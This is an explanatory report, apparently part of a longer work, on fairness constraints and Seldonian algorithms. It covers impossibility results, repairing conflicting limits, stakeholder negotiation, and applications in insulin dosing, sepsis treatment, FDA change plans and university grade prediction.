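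Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no predictions. In every group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the precision, meaning the share of people flagged by the model who really are positive.

The equation explains a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, that difference alone would make the false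 positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

### A case where the tolerance decides

Suppose a clinic's model flags patients who may have a disease. The base rate is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The clinic wants the same precision (0.8) and the same false negative rate (0.3) in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the disease | 200 | 400 |
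| Have the disease, flagged | 140 | 280 |
| Healthy, flagged | 35 | 70 |
| Precision | 140/175 = 0.8 | 280/350 = 0.8 |
| False negative rate | 60/200 = 0.3 | 120/400 = 0.3 |
| **False positive rate** | 35/800 = 0.044 | 70/600 = 0.117 |

Given the other figures, the false positive rates must differ by 0.073. No model can meet all the clinic's limits if the clinic also caps this gap at 0.05, but a cap of 0.10 would not conflict with the other limits.

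To reach a gap of 0.05, something else has to change. Any one of these changes would be enough:

| Change | What it means for patients |
|---|---|
| Precision rises to 0.85 in both groups | Fewer false alarms, but this takes a better model |
| False negative rate rises to 0.52 in both groups | The model misses more than half of the sick patients |
| False negative rate rises to 0.44 in group B | The model misses 55 more sick patients in group B |
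| Precision falls to 0.72 in group A | The model flags 18 more healthy patients in group A |

Without a maximum false negative rate for each group, the algorithm may choose the second option.

The conflict also depends on requiring the other two measures to be exactly equal across groups. If precision and false negative rates may also differ by up to 0.05 each, the clinic could use a model with precision of 0.775 in group A and 0.825 in group B, and false negative rates of 0.275 and 0.325. The gap in false positive rates is then only 0.043.

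Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that such small tolerances make many supposedly impossible combinations possible. Users can estimate the base rates from their data and they choose the tolerances themselves, so they can check for a conflict before training anything. For limits on the gaps in accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates, Bell and colleagues calculate what share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates is feasible:

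4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

Here γ is the tolerance for each gap and ε is the difference between the base rates. When the base rates differ by 0.2, a tolerance of 0.05 leaves 75% of the pairs feasible, and a tolerance of 0.01 leaves 19%. These percentages include useless models, such as one that decides by tossing a coin.

The researchers also searched five real data sets for groups of people that a model could select without breaking the limits, this time using precision in place of accuracy and capping it at 70%. In Taiwanese loan data, where the base rates were 24% for men and 21% for women, they found a suitable selection at every size they considered. They found none in results from a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in cities. They also found none in another exam, where the base rates were 11% for boys and 4% for girls, so a difference of a few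 percentage points can matter when the outcome is rare. Because the search used the true outcomes, which a model wouldn't know, it shows that acceptable selections exist but not that a model could find them.

For models that output scores, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) provides a similar check. The difference in base rates, multiplied by the average distance between people's scores and their outcomes (0 or 1), can be at most

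2τ + d

where τ is how far each group's average score may be from its base rate, and d is the largest gap allowed between the groups' average scores, among people with the disease or among those without it. With base rates of 0.2 and 0.4 and an average distance of 0.3, the product is 0.06. Tolerances of τ = 0.01 and d = 0.03 add up to only 0.05, so they conflict. Raising d to 0.05 removes this contradiction, although it doesn't prove that a suitable model exists.

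### Why NSF does not reveal the cause

A clinic that gets No Solution Found would like to know whether to collect more data or change its limits. The table continues the example, with precision and false negative rates still equal across groups. It shows the safety test only for the gap in false positive rates, using Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 and assuming an observed gap of 0.073.

| Healthy patients per group in the safety data | Upper bound on the gap | Limit of 0.10 | Limit of 0.05 |
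|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.139 | NSF | NSF |
| 20,000 | 0.094 | Passes | NSF |
| 2,000,000 | 0.075 | Passes | NSF |

With 2,000 patients per group, the clinic gets NSF for both limits. It could meet the first by collecting data on about 12,000 healthy patients per group, but no amount of data would let it meet the second. Thomas and colleagues list as an open question how an algorithm could explain whether it returned NSF because the limits conflict or because it had too little data.

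In one of their diabetes simulations, the researchers knew why the algorithm returned NSF. They limited the time patients spent with high blood sugar, while the objective mainly penalized low blood sugar, so the limit conflicted with the objective rather than with another limit. There were only 27 policies to choose from, and the researchers verified in the simulator that each one either broke the limit or scored worse on the objective than the current treatment. NSF was therefore the right answer, and the algorithm returned it on every trial. A real clinic can't check every possible model this way.

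The clinic can still narrow down the cause by first putting its estimated base rates into Chouldechova's equation. If the limits are incompatible even at the most favorable ends of the confidence intervals for those rates, more data probably won't help. If they are compatible, the clinic can check whether the candidate appears to meet each limit before the safety test adds its margin. If it does, the test may just need more records. This is a likely explanation for algorithms that use strict bounds, which Thomas and colleagues say tend to need too much data to be practical.

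A candidate that appears to break a limit is the hardest case to interpret. The limits may conflict, there may be too few records to select a good candidate, or the search may have missed one. The clinic can retrain without one limit at a time to see which removal lets the candidate meet the rest. It should use only the candidate data for this, because repeated runs on the safety data weaken the guarantee.

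### Deciding which limit gives way

*Deleting limits.* Car buyers sometimes ask for features that a manufacturer can't combine. *An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021) describes how software can find the smallest sets of requirements to delete so that the rest can be met. The software looks for minimal conflicts, which are sets of requirements that can't all be met together but become compatible if any one is removed. A repair has to delete at least one requirement from each conflict.

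Suppose the clinic has four limits for its 2,000 patients:

1. Precision is 0.8 in both groups.
2. The false negative rate is 0.3 in both groups.
3. False positive rates differ by at most 0.05.
4. The model flags at most 250 patients, because the clinic can't examine more.

The first three limits conflict, as shown above. The limit on false negatives also conflicts with the cap of 250, because finding 70% of the 600 sick patients means flagging at least 420 people. Deleting the limit on false negatives resolves both conflicts. Otherwise, the clinic would have to delete the cap and either the precision limit or the limit on false positives. Deleting as few limits as possible therefore means removing the protection against missed disease, which the clinic may least want to give up.

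Users of this method have to identify the requirements they are willing to negotiate and then choose among the repairs. The method also needs a program that can check whether a set of requirements is consistent. This check is straightforward for car parts, but for statistical limits the result depends on base rates and on how good a model can be, and the clinic can only estimate both.

*Relaxing limits at the lowest cost.* Deleting a limit is excessive if loosening it slightly would be enough. An algorithm can instead allow each limit i to be exceeded by an amount sᵢ and look for the model θ with the lowest total cost:

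minimize Σ cᵢsᵢ, subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here cᵢ is the penalty per unit of exceeding limit i. Jung and colleagues' pairwise method uses the same idea when it allows some violations of people's judgments.

The clinic could resolve its first conflict by raising its tolerance for the gap in false positive rates by 2.3 percentage points, or by letting the false negative rate in group B be 13.8 points higher than in group A. The first change is better if every point is equally bad, and the second is better if the clinic considers a point of the false positive gap more than six times as bad as a point of the false negative gap. The user has to decide how bad each kind of point is, which is much like choosing the penalty weight λ that the hiring manager had no way to determine. The decision is somewhat easier here because it concerns only the excess over a limit, and the clinic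 can see the tradeoff in percentage points. The algorithm should set the relaxed limits using the candidate data, so that the safety test can check them on unseen records.

*Ranking limits.* A user who can't put a number on each limit's importance may still be able to rank the limits. The algorithm then tries to satisfy them in that order. It can also test a single candidate in the same order, stop at the first failure and report which limits passed. As with thresholds tested in a fixed order, each test can use the full δ. The clinic might learn that the model meets its limits on false negatives and precision but not the one on false positives, and then decide whether to use it. But a ranking doesn't show how much more important one limit is than another, so the algorithm may badly violate a lower-ranked limit to avoid a tiny violation of a higher-ranked one.

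The right order depends on what happens to the people the model flags. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence. Under that policy, a gap of 0.073 in false positive rates means that, among defendants who would not reoffend, one group serves an average of 0.9 months more than the other. If a high-risk rating leads to support rather than punishment, people lose out when the model misses them, so false negatives may deserve the higher rank.

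*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) asks people to assign weights to accuracy and eight fairness measures instead of setting limits. Each fairness measure is a ratio, as in the 80% rule, and a value of 1 means equal treatment. The measures differ in whether they compare individuals or groups, whether they cover everyone or only people who truly qualify, and whether they treat differences in qualifications between groups as legitimate or as the result of systemic inequality. The researchers connect the last two views to conservative and progressive politics, respectively.

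Weights can't contradict each other, so this method avoids NSF. However, a model can do very badly on a measure with a small weight, and nobody can say in advance how badly. Rahman and colleagues want several stakeholders to negotiate the weights so that developers don't impose their own views, but the stakeholders then need a way to agree.

### EARN Fairness: choosing measures as a group

Most of the studies described so far asked people for their views one at a time. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) also had its participants negotiate. EARN stands for "explain, ask, review and negotiate". The 18 participants had no background in AI and took the role of people whose credit an AI model rates. Their average age was 28, and the researchers recruited them through public and university social media channels.

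Each participant first spent an hour alone with a researcher and a program that explained eight fairness measures. Six compare groups, such as men and women, or subgroups, such as young women and older men. The other two concern individuals. The program defined each measure in words and showed the result in a chart. For measures that compare groups, participants could then open a view in which every applicant was an icon, sorted into colored boxes, typically by group, actual credit rating and predicted rating. The formula appeared below, filled in with the number of people in each box. Participants could also change a rating and watch the fairness results update. At the end, they ranked their three favorite measures, set tolerances and explained their reasons.

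Seven participants put conditional statistical parity first, which requires equal rates of favorable predictions among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as job type. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, which compares each person with similar applicants; two of them named both. Nobody put demographic parity first, which was also the case in the researchers' related study of 26 people. Participants who liked conditional statistical parity said it focuses on what people can control or have achieved, but one objected that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing people with the same history can hide discrimination.

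The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences. One person didn't attend. Each team had an hour to agree on a measure, and every member had to approve it.

- **Team 1 voted.** It eliminated the least popular measures until two remained, then split three to three. After discussing the reasons, members agreed to use conditional statistical parity for subgroups first, and counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complains.
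- **Team 2** had each member defend their choices in turn, but nobody changed their mind. It tried voting, which failed because members would accept only a unanimous result. The team eventually combined conditional statistical parity with both individual measures.
- **Team 3** held a debate that two members dominated. It chose counterfactual fairness first, followed by conditional statistical parity for subgroups that include at least age and gender.

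All three teams reached agreement by combining measures, although four of the 17 members did not get their first choice. This was a reasonable compromise, but the teams didn't settle the harder questions of tolerance and failure probability, and nobody trained a model to check whether it could satisfy the chosen measures together. Each extra measure also needs data. The program used 200 test applicants, and dividing them by age, gender and, say, four types of job makes 16 cells with 12 or 13 people each. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin on an approval rate in such a cell is more than 40 percentage points either way, so a safety test would almost certainly return NSF.

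Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and didn't include bankers or policymakers. Eight participants found the program mentally demanding. None of the participants had money at stake, which probably made compromise easier.

### Asking people who never meet

Bringing stakeholders together is often impractical. In an online survey, researchers randomly assigned 739 crowdworkers to four stakeholder roles and asked them to rank five models by the accuracy and fairness measures they considered most important. Their priorities suited their roles, and telling them about the other three groups didn't change those priorities. This resembles what happened when the members of Team 2 explained their choices to each other.

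Participants' demographics and attitudes toward the decision also affected their rankings, so a survey's result depends on who fills each role. The crowdworkers were only playing these roles, and people who had to live with the outcome might respond differently to what others want. Still, the survey suggests that exchanging information isn't enough to produce agreement and that a group also needs a rule for combining its members' preferences.

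### Averages, votes, bargains and vetoes

The EARN participants set tolerances individually and never had to combine them. The table shows the limits that three simple rules for combining their answers would have produced for the largest acceptable gap between groups.

| | Members' tolerances | Average | Median | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 2%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 10% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2% |
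| Team 2 | 0%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 20%, 30% | 10.8% | 5% | 0% |
| Team 3 (members present) | 0%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 17% | 10.4% | 10% | 0% |

**Averaging** takes everyone's answer into account but can produce a limit that few people want. Four of Team 2's six members would accept a gap of at most 5%, yet the average is more than twice that. A member can also shift the average by exaggerating. If the member who said 30% had said 100%, the average would have risen to 22.5%, while the median would have stayed at 5%. Combining people's feedback on loan decisions caused a similar problem. The combined model widened gaps that models trained on individual feedback had narrowed.

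Majority voting on a single numerical limit leads to the median, as long as everyone prefers limits closer to their own first choice. This protects against extreme answers, but a small group that suffers most of the harm can lose every vote.

Voting on several limits separately can produce a contradiction. Suppose three members of the clinic's ethics committee each want two of its first three limits. One wants equal precision and equal false negative rates, another wants equal precision and a small gap in false positives, and the third wants equal false negative rates and a small gap in false positives. Each member's two limits are compatible, and each limit wins two votes to one, but no model can meet all three. The committee should therefore vote on complete sets of limits that someone has checked for conflicts.

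**Bargaining** lets people trade a concession on one limit for a gain on another. A common formal version, Nash bargaining, selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains compared with having no agreement. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 paper, simulates negotiations over a "contract" with three parts: the allowed disparity between groups, the weight given to harms and the amount of accuracy people are willing to lose. (The paper calls the allowed disparity δ, but it corresponds to the tolerance, not the failure probability.)

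All 20 stakeholders in the simulation were software agents. Over 150 rounds, a method that started from the stakeholders' median positions and then applied Nash bargaining scored 4.06 on total satisfaction, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. The combined method reached agreement in every round, while a rule requiring unanimity never did. These results depend on the preferences the researchers gave the agents, and the scores measure satisfaction with the agreement rather than what happens to the people a model later judges. Real people agreed unanimously in all three EARN teams, probably because they could combine measures instead of settling on one set of numbers.

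**Vetoes** protect people who would lose a vote. If every member can block a looser limit, the strictest tolerance applies. In two of the three teams, that would be 0%, which no safety test on a finite sample can confirm, so the lender would get NSF and keep its current process. Keeping the current process may be acceptable in medicine when the current treatment is safe. It makes less sense when people are complaining about that process, because one person could then block a model that would reduce the harm. A narrower veto seems better. For example, patients in group B could have the final say on how many sick people in their group the model may miss, but not on the clinic's other limits. The software should also check that the level they choose is achievable.

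### The objection about power

Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) argue in *Negotiating AI fairness* that experts and the public can negotiate their differences over fairness only if the public gains more power over how systems are built. They interviewed computer scientists and social scientists, and ran a survey and workshops with members of the public, including migrants and other groups at risk of discrimination. Participants sometimes had conflicting ideas of fairness. For instance, a bank might want its system to be impartial, while its clients might want it to consider their personal circumstances.

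In bargaining theory, the limit two parties agree on depends on what each would get without an agreement. Suppose a bank and its borrowers negotiate a tolerance between 0 and 20 percentage points, and with each additional point the bank gains one unit and the borrowers lose one. If both sides would get nothing without an agreement, Nash bargaining gives a tolerance of 10. But if the bank can keep using its current model, which has a gap of 16 points, it has no reason to accept a stricter limit, and the borrowers have no reason to accept a looser one, so they settle on 16. A law prohibiting the current model would change this outcome, but a better negotiation procedure wouldn't.

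Gibin and colleagues describe forms of participation ranging from consultation, where people help improve the user experience, to ownership, where they help decide what a system is for. They warn of "participation washing", in which the organization keeps all the real power. EARN let participants choose among measures, but the researchers had already chosen the eight options, the data and the groups to compare. Participants could not decide that a bank shouldn't use such a model at all.

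The Seldonian framework has the same weakness. It lets users state limits without help from a machine-learning specialist, but in lending the user is the lender, not the borrower. The lender also chooses the objective and the data, and it can loosen a limit after the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) or ignore the result. Even so, a written limit gives outsiders something definite to check, unlike a general promise of fairness. An independent body could hold the safety data, run the test and publish both the limit and the result, so the lender couldn't quietly change the limit. The lender would have to agree to this in a contract or be required to do it by law.

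## Medicine: insulin dosing and other treatment decisions

Nobody appears to have used a Seldonian method to treat a patient so far, although medicine may seem a natural place for enforceable limits because regulators already check medical devices against written criteria. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on simulated people with diabetes, and other researchers applied a related method to old hospital records. UMass Amherst presents insulin dosing and sepsis treatment as possible uses of Seldonian algorithms, but its toolkit's website lists no clinic or hospital that uses them.

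### The insulin experiment

The bolus calculator in the 2019 experiment uses a simple formula:

injection = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

The first part corrects blood sugar that is already too high, and the second covers the meal. CF, the correction factor, is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar, in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). CR, the carbohydrate ratio, is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. The target blood sugar is 108 mg/dL.

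The best values of CF and CR differ from person to person, and a physician can't calculate them from age and weight. The experiment assumes that the physician can give a range for each, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. For a 60-gram meal and a blood sugar of 158, these ranges allow doses from 8.8 to 12.1 units. The algorithm must stay within these ranges, but some of the values they allow are harmful. For the main simulated patient, a CR of about 10 is close to ideal, while 8.5 causes frequent hypoglycemia.

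Each day, the calculator draws one pair of settings at random from the range. The algorithm then searches for a smaller range to draw from in future. It uses importance sampling to estimate how each of 27 candidates, all a quarter the size of the original, would perform.

To define the constraint, the researchers gave every minute of the day a penalty for low blood sugar:

penalty = (108 − reading)² / 1,623 if the reading is below 108, and 0 otherwise

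A reading 50 points below the target is penalized four times as much as one 25 points below. The constraint requires, with δ = 0.05, that this patient's average penalty be no higher under the new range than under the old one, whereas the usual evidence for a new insulin calculator shows that it works better on average across a group of people. The objective includes the same penalty and also penalizes readings above 108, but half as heavily at the same distance from the target.

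Thomas and colleagues ran the experiment in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of animal trials. The main patient was a simulated adult who ate three meals a day of random sizes at random times. The researchers ran 200 trials with amounts of data ranging from five days to a year. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm without the constraint, so only the penalty in the objective discouraged low blood sugar.

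The Seldonian version returned a new range in some trials after one month of data and in every trial after about five months. In 200 trials, it never chose a range that made low blood sugar worse, so its true probability of doing so is probably below 1.5%. The penalty-based version returned a new range every time, but with little data it often chose one that increased low blood sugar. Some of its choices were worse than the original range even on its own objective, so the problem was too little data, which a heavier penalty would not have solved.

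After about 75 days, at least 95% of the penalty-based version's choices were acceptable. The Seldonian version began to return new ranges frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay. But a physician using the penalty-based version would have no way of knowing when it had reached that point.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with ten simulated adults, four constraints and 32 trials each. They kept the same starting range, although it suited some of the adults poorly. They report that the Seldonian version's failure rate was well below 5% in every case, while the penalty-based version often broke the constraints.

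In some ways, the experiment's task was easier than it would be in a clinic. The researchers picked the physician's range after simulating the results of many settings. They also used a second simulated patient, who responded much like the first, to make their estimates more precise, though the results were only slightly weaker without the second patient. The calculator ignored insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulated patients did not exercise.

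The constraint also doesn't protect the patient while the calculator is collecting data. For one to five months, the patient would sometimes get settings that cause frequent hypoglycemia. The constraint uses those months as its baseline, so "no worse than before" means no worse than settings drawn at random from the whole range. If the physician would otherwise have kept CR at 10, a new range could meet the constraint and still be worse than that treatment.

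Thomas and colleagues say neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use. They recommend that medical researchers first run more realistic simulations with the calculator and limits they plan to use.

### Two definitions of low blood sugar

The researchers let clinicians decide what the algorithm should limit, which might be the time a patient spends with low blood sugar or how low it gets. The main experiment used the penalty above, which reflects severity. Another version limited the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL, the researchers' threshold for hypoglycemia. That version needed more data, probably because fewer readings count toward the limit.

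Both definitions are reasonable, but they can lead to different treatments. The table compares four settings for an invented patient whose other readings are all 108 or higher.

| | Minutes a day at 50 mg/dL | Minutes at 65 | Minutes at 90 | Time at or below 70 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current settings | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 min | 32 |
| Settings A | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 min | 28 |
| Settings B | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 min | 33 |
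| Settings C | 0 | 0 | 180 | 0 min | 36 |

Settings B and C are acceptable if the physician limits time spent low, but only A is acceptable if the physician limits the penalty. C eliminates hypoglycemia but fails the penalty limit because the penalty applies to every reading below 108, including healthy ones. Many physicians would consider C the best option and would be surprised that the algorithm rejects it. Starting the penalty at 70 instead of 108 would fix this.

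Clinicians also have to decide whether less high blood sugar can make up for more low blood sugar. One version of the experiment allowed this tradeoff because it used the whole objective as the constraint. With its weights, spending 30 fewer minutes a day at 208 mg/dL would offset spending 44 more minutes at 50 mg/dL, a trade few physicians would accept.

The opposite choice is to forbid any increase in time spent with high blood sugar (180 mg/dL or above). With that limit, the algorithm usually returned NSF for eight of the ten simulated adults. However, the two goals don't always conflict. When the researchers gave the main patient a worse starting range (20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF), the algorithm reduced both low and high blood sugar.

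### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses for a given patient are often unclear. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) used a Seldonian method to learn a dosing policy from the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients.

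The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 types, based on 48 measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. For each type, the policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It earns 100 points if the patient survives and loses 100 if the patient dies. A second score adds 10 points each time the policy chooses a treatment that doctors gave fewer than 10 times for that type of condition. With so few cases, a few lucky recoveries can make a treatment look excellent.

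The user gives each score a weight, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the best weighted total. The constraints require the policy to do at least as well as the doctors on each score separately, so that a badly chosen weight can't make either score worse than the doctors'. The table shows the estimated results for one of the researchers' two methods.

| What the user wants | Limits | Survival score | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
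|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | No | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Yes | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Survival and common treatments equally | No | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Survival and common treatments equally | Yes | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Common treatments only | No | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| Common treatments only | Yes | 76.1 | 0.07 |

Without limits, a user who asked only for survival got a policy that doubled the rare-treatment score and treated patients more aggressively than doctors did. Doctors most often gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 types of condition, but the policy recommended them in 562 of those (78%), and in large doses for more than half of the 562. A policy with limits and equal weights recommended them in 93 (13%). The limits may not explain this difference, because with equal weights the two scores were nearly the same with or without limits. Satija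 and colleagues note that weights that work this well without limits are rare.

The researchers also tried deleting treatments that doctors had given fewer than 100 times, instead of scoring them. The estimated survival score of a policy trained without limits on the remaining data fell to 11. Their method, which scores rare treatments separately, reached 87 with the same cutoff. Some unusual treatments may be important, so rarity is only a rough measure of danger.

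All these survival scores are estimates from stored records. A score of 97.7 would mean that almost every patient survived, which better dosing alone is unlikely to achieve. The estimates assume that the recorded measurements include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. If doctors gave vasopressors to patients who looked sicker in ways nobody recorded, the drugs will appear less effective than they are, even in a larger database.

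The formal guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. For the method in the table, the new policy's score may fall below the doctors' by up to

ε × V / (1 − γ)

where ε controls how far the policy may depart from the doctors' choices when data are scarce, V is the highest possible score, and γ is a discount on later outcomes, set at 0.99. The smallest ε in the paper's tests on artificial problems was 0.01. With that value and V = 100, the guarantee would allow the survival score to drop by 100 points, half of the entire scale. The method did much better than this in the artificial problems, where the researchers could calculate the true results and its failure rate stayed below the chosen δ of 0.1. For sepsis, nobody can check the true results without treating patients, and Satija and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as evidence that the policies are ready for intensive care.

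### Limits in today's insulin systems

Many people with type 1 diabetes already use software that adjusts their insulin automatically. A sensor measures glucose, and an algorithm changes how much insulin a pump delivers, typically every few minutes. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these systems predict glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and that some combine the predictions with fixed safety rules. Unlike the Seldonian calculator, these systems have been tested on patients in randomized trials. In a trial of 82 older adults, automation reduced the share of time that glucose was below 70 mg/dL from 2.57% to 1.58%.

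Patients and clinicians control these systems mainly through a glucose target. Some of the six approved systems counted in the review *Closed-loop therapy* also have settings for situations such as illness or exercise. Omnipod 5, for example, has an activity feature that raises the target to 150 mg/dL and reduces automatic insulin delivery (*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*). CamAPS FX, a smartphone app, offers the widest choice, letting users set any target from 80 to 198 mg/dL and change it every half hour.

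Ware, Bergford and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, analyzed data from 8,604 CamAPS FX users in 11 countries. The table gives the median time below 70 mg/dL and the average time above 180 for some of the targets.

| Target (mg/dL) | Time below 70 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 4.5% | 14% |
| 100–119 (includes the default, 105) | 2.2% | 25% |
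| 140–159 | 1.4% | 34% |
| 180–199 | 0.8% | 44% |

A target is the level the algorithm aims for, so it doesn't limit how often blood sugar falls too low. Guidelines recommend spending less than 4% of the time below 70. With a target of 90–99, the median time below 70 was 1.8% among users aged 66 and over but 4.2% among the youngest children. A clinician who wants to keep a patient under 4% has to choose a target, watch the results and adjust it. Penalty weights require the same trial and error, although a glucose target is much easier to understand. The clinician can't use the table to predict how changing the target would affect one patient, because people who are prone to low blood sugar may choose higher targets.

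Some of these systems learn from their users. CamAPS FX adapts its dosing over time, and the iLet needs only the patient's body weight to start and then adjusts itself. The fixed safety rules in such systems apply while the software doses insulin. A device could also have a Seldonian safety test, which would check a new policy before the system starts using it.

More settings are useful only if people know how to use them. *Hybrid closed‐loop systems in UK type 1 diabetes care* reports a survey of 637 health professionals in which 41.5% were not at all confident about advising patients on CamAPS FX with one compatible pump, and 22.3% were not at all confident with the other. Respondents were more confident about the three other systems in the survey, which offer fewer targets. A device that let physicians write their own limits would probably require even more training.

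### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Medical software that learns will change after the FDA approves it. Significant changes normally require a new application, but a 2022 law allows manufacturers to include a plan for future changes in the original one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says the plan should describe each change, specify the tests and criteria it must pass, and assess its benefits and risks. These recommendations are not legally binding. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

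A change that follows the plan and passes its tests doesn't need another application, but *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change does need one if it falls outside the plan or fails its criteria. The manufacturer can instead drop the change and keep the existing version, much as a physician keeps the current treatment after an NSF result.

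One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles a behavioral constraint. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires that the new model's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, not fall more than a fixed margin below the original's. If the original detects 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points, the constraint function is

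g = 87% − sensitivity of the new model

Suppose the new model also detects 90% of the unstable patients in the test data. With 200 such patients, an approximate 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 86.5%, so the manufacturer can't show that the model meets the limit. With 1,000 such patients, the bound is 88.4%, and the model passes.

The FDA doesn't prescribe a single δ for such tests. It asks manufacturers how they chose the criteria and sample size, how they will keep test data separate from training data, and how they will ensure that improving one measure doesn't make another unacceptably worse. It also suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for changes that software makes automatically.

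A Seldonian insulin calculator could fit into this system. The physician's range for CR and CF would be the boundary, and the limit on low blood sugar would be the criterion that each change must meet. The plan would also have to state that the changes differ from patient to patient, which the FDA permits if the manufacturer explains why they are necessary.

The test data would be harder to reconcile with the FDA's recommendations. The agency says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, but a guarantee for one patient requires that patient's own records. The manufacturer would have to justify using those records, justify the months of randomly chosen settings, and divide δ among repeated updates.

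Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer writes the criteria and the agency reviews them. Physicians learn about changes from the product's labeling and other notices, and may be able to decline an update. For physicians to set their own limits, the manufacturer's approved plan would have to specify which kinds of limit the device accepts and how it tests each one, which would make the manufacturer the designer in Seldonian terms.

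## Education: grade prediction and tutoring

Researchers have tested Seldonian algorithms on real students' records, but no school or university appears to use one yet. Teachers can already write rules for the chatbots their pupils use, though usually without a guarantee that the chatbots will follow them.

### Predicting university grades

Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Their models used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. A university could use such predictions to screen applicants. As in the hiring example, they limited the difference in average prediction error between women and men, here to at most 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05.

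| Method | Women's average error minus men's |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, three versions | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The first three methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. If a gap of 0.28 splits evenly, predictions average 0.14 too high for men and 0.14 too low for women. Grades in these data cluster near the top of the scale, so a gap of this size could easily change who is admitted.

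A penalty weight of 1 nearly solved the problem, but the researchers judged from the spread of the results that it would still break the limit more than 5% of the time. The right weight in the hiring example was about 4.9, so a user couldn't have reused that weight here. The constrained versions did not depend on finding the right weight, and their predictions were only slightly less accurate overall.

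The researchers trained each model 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and the constrained versions never returned NSF. But any two of these training sets share all but one of their records, so the runs were nearly identical and don't measure how often the algorithm would fail on new data. The 95% figure comes from the t-test and its assumptions.

As with refused borrowers, universities have no outcomes for rejected applicants, so the guarantee doesn't cover everyone a university would screen. The limit protects only against a gap between women and men, but ACT's *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (2025) warns that grade predictions can also be too high or too low for low-income and minority students.

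### Five definitions of fairness

In a second experiment, the models predicted whether a student's average would be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues enforced five fairness measures, one at a time, each with δ = 0.05. For each limit, the last column gives an invented result that would just meet it.

| Measure | Limit | A result the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate-impact ratio | At least 0.80 | Predicts high grades for 50% of men and 40% of women |
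| Demographic parity | Gap of at most 0.15 | Predicts high grades for 50% of men and 35% of women |
| Equal opportunity | Gap of at most 0.20 | Misses 10% of high-performing men and 30% of high-performing women |
| Predictive equality | Gap of at most 0.20 | Wrongly predicts high grades for 30% of low-performing men and 10% of low-performing women |
| Equalized odds | Two gaps that add up to at most 0.35 | Gaps of 0.20 and 0.15 in the two error rates |

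For each amount of training data, the researchers ran 250 trials, training models on randomly drawn students and testing them on others. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limits in fewer than 5% of trials for every measure and every amount of data. Standard algorithms typically broke the limits however much data they had.

The researchers also tested Fairlearn and a method called Fairness Constraints, which both train models to be fair but have no safety test. Each broke the limits for some measures and data sizes. With small training sets, this often happened even for measures the methods were designed to enforce. The comparison is less even for the other measures, because the version of Fairlearn they tested supported only two of the five and Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact.

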